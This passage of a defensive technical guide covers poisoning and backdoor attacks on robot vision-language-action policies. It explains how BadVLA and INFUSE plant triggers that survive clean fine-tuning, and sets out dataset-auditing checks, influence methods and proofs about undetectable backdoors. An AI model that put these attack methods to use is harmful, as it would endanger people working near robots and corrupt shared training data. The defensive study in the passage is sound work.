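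Dividing the data leaves each model with much less to learn from. Levine and Feizi split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard test of image recognition, into 50 groups. The models' vote was about 70% accurate, whereas ordinary models trained on all the images exceed 90%. In return, at least half of the test images had a certificate against nine inserted training images. For handwritten digits, which are much easier to recognize, at least half had a certificate against over 500 inserted images.

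Robot datasets are usually too small to split this way. Dividing Bühler and Schutera's 320 training episodes among 50 policies would leave about six for each. Community version 3 would provide about 1,000 episodes per group, but each group would contain only four or five contributors and a mixture of robots and tasks. Curators could use fewer groups to give each policy more data, but each vote could then withstand fewer corrupted groups. With ten groups, even a unanimous vote could withstand only four corrupted ones.

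Training 50 policies takes roughly as much compute as training one if the total number of training steps stays the same. If each policy instead needs the 100,000 steps that Bühler and Schutera used for their initial training, the total is five million steps.

Running the policies also takes a lot of memory. Cadene and colleagues measured SmolVLA's peak memory use at 1.75 gigabytes on a consumer graphics card, so 50 copies would need about 88 gigabytes. Running the copies one after another would save memory but make the robot wait for its next actions. ACT, a smaller policy for single tasks, needs only about 0.2 gigabytes, so 50 copies would fit on the same card. Cadene and colleagues say that ACT can learn a task from as few as 50 real demonstrations, so a curator training 50 copies would need about 2,500 demonstrations of one task, from at least 50 contributors.

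The March 2026 guidance also recommends comparing models trained on different data, but warns that the cost may make this impractical in lower-risk situations. This caveat seems right for uses such as a hobbyist's brick-placing arm.

A more basic problem is that most robot policies output continuous numbers, such as a target of 41.3 degrees for one joint, and 50 policies will rarely agree on the exact number. A developer could divide each joint's range into small intervals and let the policies vote for one. But the votes may spread over several neighbouring intervals, and if the winner has eight votes and the runner-up seven, one corrupted group can change the result.

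The median, or middle value, works better in some cases. If an attacker corrupts nine of 50 policies, the new median must lie between the 16th and 35th smallest of the original values. This limit is useful when the clean policies nearly agree. When they don't, the median can be dangerous even without poisoned data. If half the policies would move the arm to the left of a cup and half to the right, the median could send it straight into the cup. Small errors within the allowed range could also add up, as they do in SilentDrift.

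Voting is therefore better suited to the few robot decisions that have clear options, such as whether to open the gripper, which object to pick up or whether to stop. A vote on opening the gripper could block DropVLA's effect, as long as the attacker hadn't reached too many groups. It wouldn't certify the arm's path between those decisions. Neither *Deep Partition Aggregation* nor *COPA* includes a test on a robot arm, so it is still unknown how much skill an arm would lose in exchange for the guarantee.

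## Checking a dataset before training on it

Someone has to examine the episodes themselves, because provenance records and limits on contributors don't show whether a particular episode is poisoned. Community version 3 has more than 50,000 episodes, so it makes sense to run the quick automatic checks first, on the exact revision that will be used for training, and leave the slower checks until last.

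The table lists the checks in that order. Bühler and Schutera used the "frozen-picture episodes", and three of them were enough to disable a robot arm. The entries are inferences from how researchers made their poisoned data, because no published study appears to have run these checks on deliberately poisoned robot episodes.

| Check | Could expose | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Files and formats | Damaged or incomplete episodes | All the published poisoning attacks |
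| Instruction against video | GoBA, frozen-picture episodes | State Backdoor, SilentDrift |
| Actions against recorded motion | State Backdoor, BackdoorVLA, frozen-picture episodes | GoBA |
| Repeated frames | Frozen-picture episodes | GoBA, State Backdoor, SilentDrift |
| Influence on the trained policy | Episodes that lower ordinary success | Backdoors whose trigger is absent from the trials |

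### Files and formats

Hugging Face's work on community version 3 shows what a format check finds. Hugging Face started with 851 datasets and kept 791. It removed about 15 to 20 because video files were missing, and another 10 to 15 because they contained incompatible data types that crashed training at random. It gave no reason for removing the remaining datasets, roughly 25 to 35. It also repaired 16 datasets that had failed to convert to the right format.

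Hugging Face handled other faults by adjusting the training software. Datasets with more than three cameras caused thousands of errors, so Hugging Face set a limit of three images. When video timestamps were slightly off, the software used the nearest frame.

These checks tested for data that would crash training or produce warnings. Poisoned episodes do neither, because the attack works only if training succeeds. The frozen-picture episodes, for example, could have complete video files, the right number of joints and a readable instruction.

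Format checks should come first because later checks depend on them. If the video and the action table have different numbers of frames, comparing them will produce false alarms. The curator should also recalculate the dataset's statistics from the tables instead of trusting the uploaded ones.

### Comparing instructions with videos

LeRobot stores each distinct instruction once, so a curator can read a dataset's whole task list quickly. In a dataset about placing one brick, an unfamiliar word in front of a normal instruction would stand out. It would be harder to notice among instructions written by hundreds of people, and a reader would probably not suspect "carefully", which DropVLA used as a trigger.

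The next step is to check whether the robot does what the instruction says. In Zhou and colleagues' GoBA data, the robot moves a toxic box instead of the object in the instruction. This mismatch is the main visible sign of poisoning, because people recorded the demonstrations and the motion is genuine. It is also the main visible sign in the poisoned demonstrations that Huang and colleagues used, which kept the original instruction while the robot carried out a different task.

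Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, can do some of this checking. According to *OpenGVL* (2025), the SmolVLA team looked for incorrect task instructions by giving such a model the original instructions and sample frames. *OpenGVL* uses these models to score how far a task has progressed in a video. It found unclear task definitions, ambiguous labels and failed demonstrations in recent LeRobot datasets on the Hub. A progress score might also expose a frozen picture, which shows no progress, or a robot that moves the wrong object. However, *OpenGVL* was looking for poor data rather than poisoned data.

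### How MMPF combines cameras and joint data

The most thorough test of a check for wrong instructions comes from Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*. Their method, MMPF, assumes that most labels in a dataset are right and looks for episodes that resemble a different task from the one on their label. It works in four steps:

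1. Separate models turn each camera's video and the robot's joint and action data into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar episodes get similar lists.
2. For each camera and for the joint data, MMPF finds the 30 most similar episodes and counts their labels, giving closer ones more weight. It also measures how close the episode is to the average episode of each task. Together these give a probability for every task.
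3. MMPF gives each source of evidence a reliability between 0 and 1. A camera that finds every task equally likely gets 0, and one that is certain gets 1.
4. It combines the sources and flags the episode if the most probable task differs from the label.

The combination in step 4 multiplies the probabilities, with each source's reliability r as an exponent:

p(task) ∝ p₁(task)^r₁ × p₂(task)^r₂ × p₃(task)^r₃

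Suppose an episode is labeled "place the bottle", and the only other task is "pick up the bottle". The head camera is blocked and gives each task 50%, so its reliability is 0 and it has no effect on the result. The wrist camera gives "pick up" 90% (reliability 0.53), and the joint data gives it 80% (reliability 0.28). The combined probability of "pick up" is about 83%, so MMPF flags the label as wrong and suggests "pick up the bottle" instead.

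Holk and colleagues tested this by changing 30% of the labels in clean data. In the LIBERO simulations, they concentrated the errors either among easily confused tasks or in clusters of similar episodes. They measured the results with an F1 score, which reaches 100% only if a method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. MMPF scored between 88.9% and 100% across eight tests, and when it correctly flagged an episode, it always suggested the right replacement label. These conditions favoured MMPF because the researchers used the same video representation to choose which labels to change and to find them.

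The real-robot tests used random label changes, again at 30%. MMPF scored 94.3% on 1,260 tabletop demonstrations and 91.8% on 2,980 demonstrations with a bottle and a mug. The second dataset also had episodes in which the operator neglected the head camera. MMPF found 99.2% of the wrong labels but only 30.0% of the camera faults, for a reported combined detection rate of 84.9%. About one in 1,000 flagged episodes was a false alarm.

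Cleaning the labels also seemed to raise the robots' success rates. The table shows these rates for policies that Holk and colleagues trained on the real-robot data.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged episodes removed | Flagged episodes relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 73.8% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| Bottle and mug | 62.5% | Not tested | 77.5% |

The tests had only 40 or 80 trials per condition, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Removing episodes from the tabletop data lowered success at placing objects from 50% to 40%, probably because the policy had fewer examples to learn from. Relabelling avoids that loss, but it is a poor response to suspected poisoning because it keeps the attacker's images and actions in the training set.

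### Why success with honest mistakes says little about poison

MMPF compares an episode with its neighbours, so it is good at finding a correct recording with the wrong label. If someone labels a "pick up" episode as "place", comparing it with the many correctly labelled "pick up" episodes in the dataset reveals the error.

A GoBA episode has no such neighbours. "Move the toxic box to the right" isn't one of the dataset's tasks, and MMPF can only choose from those. The poisoned episode's closest neighbours might be other poisoned episodes and clean ones from the same scene, all with the same instruction, in which case MMPF would not flag the episode. If the neighbours had many different instructions, MMPF might mark the episode as unreliable. Only a test could show which is more likely.

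The frozen-picture episodes cause a different problem for MMPF, which is designed for a fixed list of tasks with several episodes each. Three episodes with a strange word in the instruction would look like a tiny new task. Community datasets already contain many unusual instructions, and Holk and colleagues say their method doesn't yet handle freely worded ones.

An attacker can also choose which episodes to alter and how, whereas MMPF's test errors followed fixed rules. A method that finds hundreds of errors in a few thousand episodes may therefore still miss three deliberately altered episodes among 50,000.

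### Checking whether the actions make sense

Many curators score demonstrations by how smooth or regular the motion is. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven such scores in a simple simulation of a robot moving an object to a goal. In one version, 40% of the demonstrations had subtle faults such as tremor or ending early. In the other, 40% had a structural fault in which the gripper opened too soon and dropped the object.

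Bedi measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random faulty one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a lower figure means the score tends to rank the faulty ones higher. Bedi also kept the best-scoring demonstrations, trained a policy on them and measured its success. The table shows five of the seven scores.

| Score | What it examines | AUROC, subtle faults | AUROC, early release | Policy success after filtering, early release |
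|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest (finds outliers) | Actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Smoothness | Actions | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Entropy (variation in actions) | Actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | Actions and the arm's path | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the typical path | The arm's path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |

Without filtering, the policy trained on early-release data succeeded in 36.0% of trials, and perfect filtering would have raised that to 62.7%. Filtering by the nearest-neighbour score recovered less than half of the difference, and none of the action-only scores gave a clear improvement. Filtering by smoothness gave the lowest success rate, below 36.0%, but with only three training runs per score, that drop could be due to chance.

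This matters for poisoning because the structural fault closely resembles the effect of DropVLA, which makes the gripper open at the wrong moment. Xu and colleagues, who developed SilentDrift, argue that standard motion filters can easily flag sudden gripper releases. Bedi's results cast doubt on that, although Bedi didn't test a filter for sudden changes in acceleration. SilentDrift's changes to the actions start and stop gradually, so a smoothness check should miss them.

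Bedi's figures come from a single simulated task with far more faulty data than most poisoning attacks use. Bedi also acknowledges choosing one fault that shows in the actions and another that shows only in the arm's path, which partly explains why the action-only scores missed the second. Even so, a curator should check where the arm went as well as how smoothly it moved.

A more promising check compares each action in the dataset with the joint positions recorded just after it. If an action sets a joint's target to 40 degrees, the measured position should approach 40 degrees a moment later. A curator can calculate the average gap for each episode and inspect the episodes where it is unusually large.

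In State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues reversed the recorded actions but left the video showing the normal movement, so the commands and the motion should disagree throughout. In the frozen-picture episodes, the action table repeats one target position for the arm while the picture never changes. Li and colleagues made BackdoorVLA's poisoned episodes by replacing the whole action sequence, which should leave a similar mismatch if the original joint data remains.

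The check might even detect SilentDrift, but only if the curator compares totals over a whole chunk of actions, because the individual errors could be smaller than a low-cost arm's normal inaccuracy.

Accidental faults can cause the same symptoms as an attack. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026), which describes a large system for collecting data from mobile robots, reports that small errors in joint sensors made policies drift slowly. Its developers corrected the sensors on each robot and also monitored for lost frames, hesitation, tremor and mismatched instructions. A large gap is therefore a reason to inspect an episode, but it doesn't prove that an attack took place.

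Checking demonstrations against speed or joint limits is a weaker test. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes poisoned demonstrations whose altered motion a real arm can still carry out, so these checks would miss them. Its proposed defence cleans the camera images while the robot is running and doesn't check the dataset.

### Looking for duplicated or frozen frames

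Software can detect frozen video by measuring how much each frame differs from the previous one. It should allow for tiny differences, because compression can slightly change a still picture between frames.

Comparing opening frames across the dataset would also reveal poisoned episodes copied from clean ones that are still in it. Bühler and Schutera made theirs this way, so each frozen picture also appears as the opening frame of another episode. The comparison wouldn't work if the clean original were missing, for instance because the attacker had uploaded only the altered copy.

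A faulty camera or a slow network can also freeze the picture. A frozen picture is more suspicious if the instruction contains a strange word or the actions don't match what the picture shows. Either way, the curator can delete the episode, since a robot would learn almost nothing useful from it.

The check will miss attacks recorded as normal moving video, including GoBA and State Backdoor. It will also miss DropVLA's red dot, because the rest of the picture keeps changing. A curator could look for the dot by comparing images from the same camera across episodes and inspecting any object or mark that appears in only a few of them.

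### Measuring an episode's influence on the policy

Influence methods estimate how a policy would change if one demonstration were missing from its training data. They make this estimate from a single trained policy, because training a new policy without each demonstration in turn would take far too long.

CUPID, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, introduced, first runs the policy and records whether each trial succeeds (+1) or fails (−1). It then estimates how strongly each demonstration encouraged the actions the robot took:

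influence on success = average over trials of (outcome × encouragement of the actions taken)

CUPID gives a negative score to a demonstration that made the robot more likely to take the actions it took in failed trials. The curator can remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, but CUPID doesn't determine how many to remove.

Agia and colleagues ran 25 trials for each real-robot task. In one task, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, but a change in the bin's weight distribution made the usual sliding movement fail every time. Selecting the training data with CUPID raised the success rate from 0% to between 84% and 88%. In another task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, but a white background often made it pull the wrong way. Using CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

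This experiment comes closest to a backdoor because the white background acted like an accidental trigger. But the background was present in the trials, so there were failures for CUPID to trace. A deliberate backdoor causes few failures until its trigger appears, so ordinary trials would give CUPID little evidence for identifying the poisoned episodes. CUPID could be more useful after someone has found a trigger and recorded the failures it causes.

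The calculation also takes about as much compute as training the policy. Agia and colleagues suggest using a small policy to select data for a large one, and data selected this way improved π0. Using a small policy is riskier for finding backdoors, because one that doesn't read instructions can't learn a trigger word. *ATHENA* (2026) proposes a faster influence method for robots that learn several tasks.

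### What researchers have tested against deliberate poison

MMPF, CUPID and Bedi's seven scores were all tested on mislabelled, faulty or unhelpful demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera list dataset auditing and detecting odd trajectories as future work, and they say it is an open question how many poisoned episodes an auditor could detect.

Researchers have tested such filters on other kinds of data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes spectral signatures, a method that examines how a trained image model represents each training example internally. Poisoned images can have different representations from clean ones, and removing the outliers greatly weakens the backdoor. Activation clustering is a similar method that sorts the examples into groups.

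These methods may not work well for a few robot episodes. *GradSentry* (2026), a study of poisoned data for language models, reports that clustering depends on the amount of data and is less reliable when one group is much smaller than the other. *GradSentry* scores each example separately to avoid this. In pooled robot data, a clean episode from a rare robot may also look more unusual than a poisoned one from a common arm.

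### How many alarms a curator should expect

Suppose a pooled dataset has 50,000 episodes, 50 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned episodes while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 45 poisoned episodes along with about 500 clean ones, and miss 5 poisoned episodes. No one has shown that a detector can do this well on poisoned robot data.

- Poisoned episodes flagged: 50 × 0.90 = 45
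- Clean episodes flagged: 49,950 × 0.01 ≈ 500
- Total flagged: about 545
- Poisoned episodes missed: 5

Only about one flagged episode in 12 is poisoned. The same detector would seem far better in a test like MMPF's, because bad episodes are 300 times as common there, at 30% of the total. Out of 1,000 episodes, it would flag 270 bad ones and seven good ones, so 97% of its alarms would be correct.

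Reviewing 545 episodes is manageable. Episodes in community version 3 last about 18 seconds on average, so watching one camera view of each would take 2.7 hours. Most of the datasets have two or three cameras, so watching every view in turn would take between five and eight hours. A reviewer who also reads the instruction and compares the actions with the recorded motion might need two minutes per episode, or about 18 hours in total. Watching a single view of every episode in the whole pool would take more than 250 hours.

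The curator could also delete all 545 without inspecting them, which would remove only 1.1% of the data. But the false alarms might come mostly from rare robots and unusual tasks, and the curator wouldn't learn whether an attack had taken place.

Grouping the alarms by contributor makes them much more informative. The average contributor to version 3 supplied about 215 episodes, so the detector would wrongly flag about two of them. If one account had uploaded all 50 poisoned episodes and nothing else, the detector would flag 45 of them. The curator could then remove the whole account's data, including the five episodes the detector missed. This wouldn't work if the attacker had spread the episodes over 50 accounts, since each would have about one alarm.

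The five missed episodes could still matter, since three were enough in Bühler and Schutera's much smaller training set. If the attacker had added only three episodes, the detector would have a 27% chance of missing at least one, assuming misses are independent. In practice, they probably wouldn't be, because an attacker's episodes tend to be alike, and a detector that misses one may well miss them all.

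## Choosing a pre-trained model whose history is unknown

People who download a base model usually can't check the episodes it was trained on, because most downloads contain only weights. Many users then fine-tune the model on demonstrations they recorded themselves. This clean data sometimes erases a backdoor, but users can't rely on it. In one set of simulated tests, a model with a backdoor planted before release failed at least 94% of trials with the trigger in view, even after clean fine-tuning.

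### How BadVLA works

*BadVLA* describes an attack by a dishonest training service, which controls how the model learns as well as the data (level 2).

A VLA's perception part turns camera images into lists of numbers, and later parts combine these with the instruction to choose actions. BadVLA first trains the perception part to produce almost the same numbers as before for ordinary images, but very different ones for images that contain the trigger. It then freezes the perception part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations, so the later parts learn to act only on numbers from ordinary images. When the trigger appears, they receive numbers unlike any from their training, and the arm gradually drifts off course.

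In simulation, with OpenVLA on the LIBERO tasks, the attack succeeded an average of 98.3% of the time when the trigger was a block of pixels, 97.8% for a mug and 96.1% for a stick. The model still completed at least 93% of its ordinary tasks. The attacker doesn't choose what the robot does instead, and *BadVLA* leaves open whether a targeted version would work.

The BadVLA researchers also tested further fine-tuning. They planted the backdoor with one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, then fine-tuned the model on each of the other three, and attack success stayed between 71% and 100%. But when Zhou and colleagues, who developed INFUSE, tested BadVLA with OpenVLA on LIBERO, its attack success averaged only 31.7% after clean fine-tuning.

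They argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker influencing the user's fine-tuning. BadVLA normally keeps the perception part frozen during later training, but it is unclear from the description of the fine-tuning test whether that part stayed frozen there too. If it did, the higher figures apply to customers whose training service also does the fine-tuning, and the lower figures are a better guide for people who fine-tune the model themselves.

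### Why INFUSE survives fine-tuning

INFUSE's attacker publishes the base model and has no further access. To find out where a backdoor might survive fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on clean data from the four LIBERO groups and from real-robot recordings, then compared the weights and outputs of each part of the model before and after.

The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the joint state and produce the actions. This makes sense if the base model can already recognise a cup and understand "pick up", and mainly has to learn new movements.

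Zhou and colleagues put the backdoor in the parts of the model that change little during fine-tuning. They trained only those parts, on a mixture of clean demonstrations and poisoned ones that contained an everyday object such as a blue mug. If the mug never appears in the user's own episodes, later fine-tuning does not correct the robot's response to it, and the weights that produce this response hardly change.

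After clean fine-tuning, attack success on OpenVLA averaged 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% with the backdoor spread over the whole model, and 10.8% with it in the parts that change most.

However, this doesn't fully explain why BadVLA faded in the same tests, because BadVLA also changes the perception part, which is stable. BadVLA may have faded because it doesn't teach the later parts a particular response to the trigger. It relies on them reacting badly to unfamiliar numbers, and fine-tuning may change how they react. Neither paper tests this explanation.

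The 10.8% figure is mildly reassuring for SmolVLA users. Shukor and colleagues trained only SmolVLA's action component on community data, so a backdoor from a poisoned community dataset would have to be in that component. If SmolVLA behaves like OpenVLA, fine-tuning might remove much of the backdoor. But SmolVLA is a different kind of model, the action component is a large part of it, and nobody has tested this. Someone who edits the weights directly could also put a backdoor in the image and language parts, which wouldn't change if the user fine-tuned only the action component.

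### The models and robots in the INFUSE tests

For OpenVLA and π0.5, Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor using 90 LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned the models on LIBERO's four test groups. For SpatialVLA, they fine-tuned on Bridge, a separate robot dataset, and tested the model in another simulator, SimplerEnv. The table shows attack success after clean fine-tuning.

| Setting | Model | INFUSE | BadVLA |
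|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO simulation | OpenVLA | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| LIBERO simulation | π0.5 | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SimplerEnv simulation | SpatialVLA | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Mean of the three simulated settings | | 91.0% | 38.8% |
| Real Franka arm | OpenVLA-OFT | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The 91.0% in the paper's abstract is the mean of all three simulated settings. The introduction reports 95.3% for LIBERO and 91.7% for SimplerEnv but omits the weaker π0.5 result.

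The real robot had to knock an object over, cover it with a towel or put it in a box. The clean model succeeded in only 29.3% of trials. The backdoored model succeeded in 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it. An owner would probably not notice the difference between 29.3% and 28.3%, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

### What the attack success rate measures

The INFUSE and BadVLA papers calculate attack success with the same formula, which compares the backdoored model with a clean one:

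attack success = (1 − backdoored success with trigger ÷ clean success with trigger) × (backdoored success without trigger ÷ clean success without trigger)

Both papers cap the result at 100%. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the OpenVLA model with INFUSE's backdoor succeeded in 2.0% of trials with the trigger and 95.6% without it. The clean model succeeded in 96.2% of trials with the trigger and 96.9% without it.

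(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 0.979 × 0.987 = 96.6%

The first factor measures how much of the clean model's success disappears in the backdoored model when the trigger is present. The second lowers the score if the backdoor has damaged ordinary performance, because that damage might alert the owner.

For attacks that only disrupt a task, *AttackVLA* (Li et al.) uses a simpler measure that subtracts the success rate with the trigger from 100%. On the Franka tasks, this would give even the clean model an attack success rate of 71%, a problem the INFUSE formula avoids.

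However, the formula counts all triggered failures equally, whether the robot stops, narrowly misses the cup or knocks everything off the table. Zhou and colleagues trained their models to produce an action chosen by the attacker, but the score doesn't measure how often the robot carried out that action. The 79.8% on the real arm therefore doesn't mean that the robot did something harmful in four out of five trials.

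The formula can also give a positive score when the trigger has no harmful effect. In the test with the backdoor in the parts that change most, the model succeeded in 76.0% of LIBERO-Object trials without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The score was still 15.3%, because the model had become worse than the clean one with or without the trigger. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. INFUSE's high scores on OpenVLA don't have this problem, because success without the trigger fell by only a few points.

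### Whether more fine-tuning helps

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored OpenVLA-OFT model on clean data alone to test whether the backdoor persisted. They used a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's chosen task. Each figure in the table comes from 500 simulated trials.

| Clean fine-tuning | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Original task completed, without trigger |
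|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

The first 1,000 steps produced most of the benefit. The next 4,000 reduced the attacker's success by 4 percentage points and ordinary success by 4.4. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's success fell partly because the robot got worse at handling objects in general.

This attacker controlled the training procedure, and the test covered one model and one group of tasks. The fine-tuning was also short, at 5,000 steps, compared with the 30,000 steps for which BadVLA's attacker trained on clean data. Longer fine-tuning might remove more of the backdoor, but the fall in ordinary success is discouraging.

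Clean fine-tuning is also unreliable for models that describe images or answer questions about them. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), clean fine-tuning left the success rate above 83% for five of six attacks on LLaVA. On Qwen3-VL, it cut one attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on its normal task fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

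The same paper proposes a repair that uses 64 clean examples to find and remove the changes a backdoor made to the weights. This cut attack success to 0% in every setting. VLAs contain similar models, so the method may be useful for robots. But it repaired only the adapter, a small connecting part, and INFUSE also puts its backdoor in the much larger image and language parts.

### Undetectable backdoors

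A user could search the model for a backdoor instead of trying to erase one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical search can succeed for some models. The paper covers classifiers, which assign inputs to categories, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to put a backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and any input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the attacker wants. Without the private key, nobody can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. Someone examining the weights might still notice the signature check.

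Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, never changes it. A base model rewritten this way would be no use to a robot owner because it couldn't learn a new task, but an attacker might be able to protect only the part that holds the backdoor.

Their other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Finding the backdoor would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers assume are too hard to solve in practice. But the proof of this covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, which are very different from a VLA.

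Three papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to practice:

- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the proof to pre-trained image classifiers of the kind people share on the Hub. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.
- Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, built a similar attack on two common types of image model. They conjecture that it is undetectable but haven't proved it.
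- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result, which holds however much computing power the defender has. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers, with some further restrictions.

### What the theory means for a robot owner

None of these papers tests a robot policy, and the proofs are not evidence that any published robot model has such a backdoor. BadVLA and INFUSE come with no proof that they are undetectable, so a search may find them. The next section covers runtime detectors such as *TMT*, whose tests included BadVLA.

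In theory, a defender who has a clean copy of the original model is also in a much better position. Eggen and colleagues assume that the user has no clean model to compare with. Choudhary and colleagues prove only that their backdoored model is hard to distinguish from a version of the original with random noise added. Anyone who has the original file can see at once that the weights are different, although the difference alone doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

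*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only submit poisoned data has less power to hide a backdoor, because if training can learn the rule for recognising a trigger from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn it too. In tests on four language models, attackers planted a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a much harder rule, neither side did better than chance.

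Kaneko's result assumes the defender has example inputs already sorted into those with the trigger and those without, but a robot owner who has never seen the robot misbehave has only examples without it. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers.

A scan that finds no backdoor can't prove a model is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove some backdoors without finding them. The method works only if the correct answers to the task have certain mathematical properties, and nobody has shown that the correct movements for a robot arm have them.

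### How to choose a base model

If a user can't be sure of finding or removing a backdoor, the model's origin matters most. A safe file format and a valid signature are useful, but neither shows how the publisher trained the model. The table compares five other criteria.

| Criterion | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known publisher | Anonymous attackers | A dishonest employee, or poison the publisher missed |
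| Disclosed training data | Poisoned episodes that outsiders can find | Undisclosed data, or edited weights |
| Reproducible training | Hidden steps in training | Poison in the disclosed data |
| Comparison with the original weights | Changes by a re-uploader | A backdoor in the original |
| Training from an earlier trusted model | Anything added after that model | A backdoor in the earlier model or the new data |

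For a hobbyist, the most practical first step is to choose a model from a known publisher. A company or university has a reputation to lose, and users know whom to contact if something goes wrong. But a known publisher may still rely on unknown contributors. Hugging Face publishes the SmolVLA base model, for example, and strangers recorded the robot data it was trained on.

**Disclosed training data.** A full list of training datasets lets outsiders check them for poisoned episodes and lets users find out whether a bad dataset went into their model, but users can't tell from the list whether it is complete. A publisher who planted a backdoor with INFUSE could list all the clean data and omit the poisoned data.

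An independent group can check a publisher's account of how a model was trained by repeating the training. To get the same weights, the group needs the same data, software and random numbers, and even small differences between computers can change the result. Goldwasser and colleagues say the publisher shouldn't choose the random numbers, because tampering with them can be enough to plant a backdoor. They suggest that the customer could supply the numbers instead.

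A publisher could also provide a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program, but producing one takes considerably more computation than the training itself. An outside laboratory could realistically retrain a small model such as SmolVLA, but retraining OpenVLA, which learned from 970,000 demonstrations, would be much harder.

For a copied or adapted model, comparison with the original weights is the strong check that takes the least effort. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, its hash should match the publisher's. If it is a fine-tuned version, a user can subtract the original weights to see which parts changed.

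INFUSE suggests that large changes in a model's image and language parts would need an explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes the parts that read joint states and produce actions. However, some honest developers do retrain the image and language parts, and nobody appears to have tested whether checking for such changes works on backdoored robot models.

Resetting a few suspicious modules probably isn't enough. When Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of the model's modules, INFUSE's attack success rate fell only from 95.3% to 90.4%. They also suggest looking for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning, but they found that many modules in clean models hardly change either.

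**Training from an earlier trusted model** removes the most uncertainty but can greatly reduce performance. The owner of the brick-placing arm could start from the image-and-text model that SmolVLA was built on and train the action component only on episodes they had checked. In Shukor and colleagues' tests, pre-training on community data raised SmolVLA's success rate by about 27 percentage points. A hobbyist may not want to lose that much performance to avoid an attack nobody has yet seen outside research. A company whose robot works near people has more reason to accept the loss, and can make up some of it by recording more demonstrations.

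When a stranger offers a fine-tuned policy along with its training episodes, it is often easier for the user to ignore the stranger's weights, check the episodes and fine-tune the official base model on them. This limits the stranger to data-only access (level 1), and the user can inspect all of that data.

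## Testing and monitoring a policy for hidden triggers

Fine-tuning the official base model on carefully checked episodes can still produce a backdoored policy, because the base model may already contain a backdoor. Owners can search for triggers before deploying the robot and monitor the policy while it runs. They can also limit the robot's force, speed and reach, so that a triggered policy does less damage.

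### Why ordinary acceptance tests miss a backdoor

In an ordinary acceptance test, the owner runs the robot on its normal task and counts the successes. This measures the clean success rate, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged, as the INFUSE backdoor did on a real robot arm.

Running more of the same trials does very little to reveal a hidden trigger. Suppose the trigger is a mug that appears in one run out of 1,000. A test of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of including the mug. If the mug did appear, the owner would see one extra failure and probably blame the lighting or a bad grasp.

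### Varying the words, objects and starting positions

Testers can improve their chances of finding a trigger by changing what the robot sees and hears. Several benchmarks do this, though to measure robustness rather than to find backdoors. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) has a pool of 3,089 simulated objects and also varies the camera, lighting, background and state of the gripper. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) provides 2,892 test runs of five VLAs on the SO-101 arm, which owners of that arm can compare with their own results. Some of its tests change the wording of the instruction, and others check whether the robot recognises that it has nothing to do. A robot that starts moving an object when its task is already complete would deserve a closer look, since GoBA makes robots carry out tasks that nobody requested.

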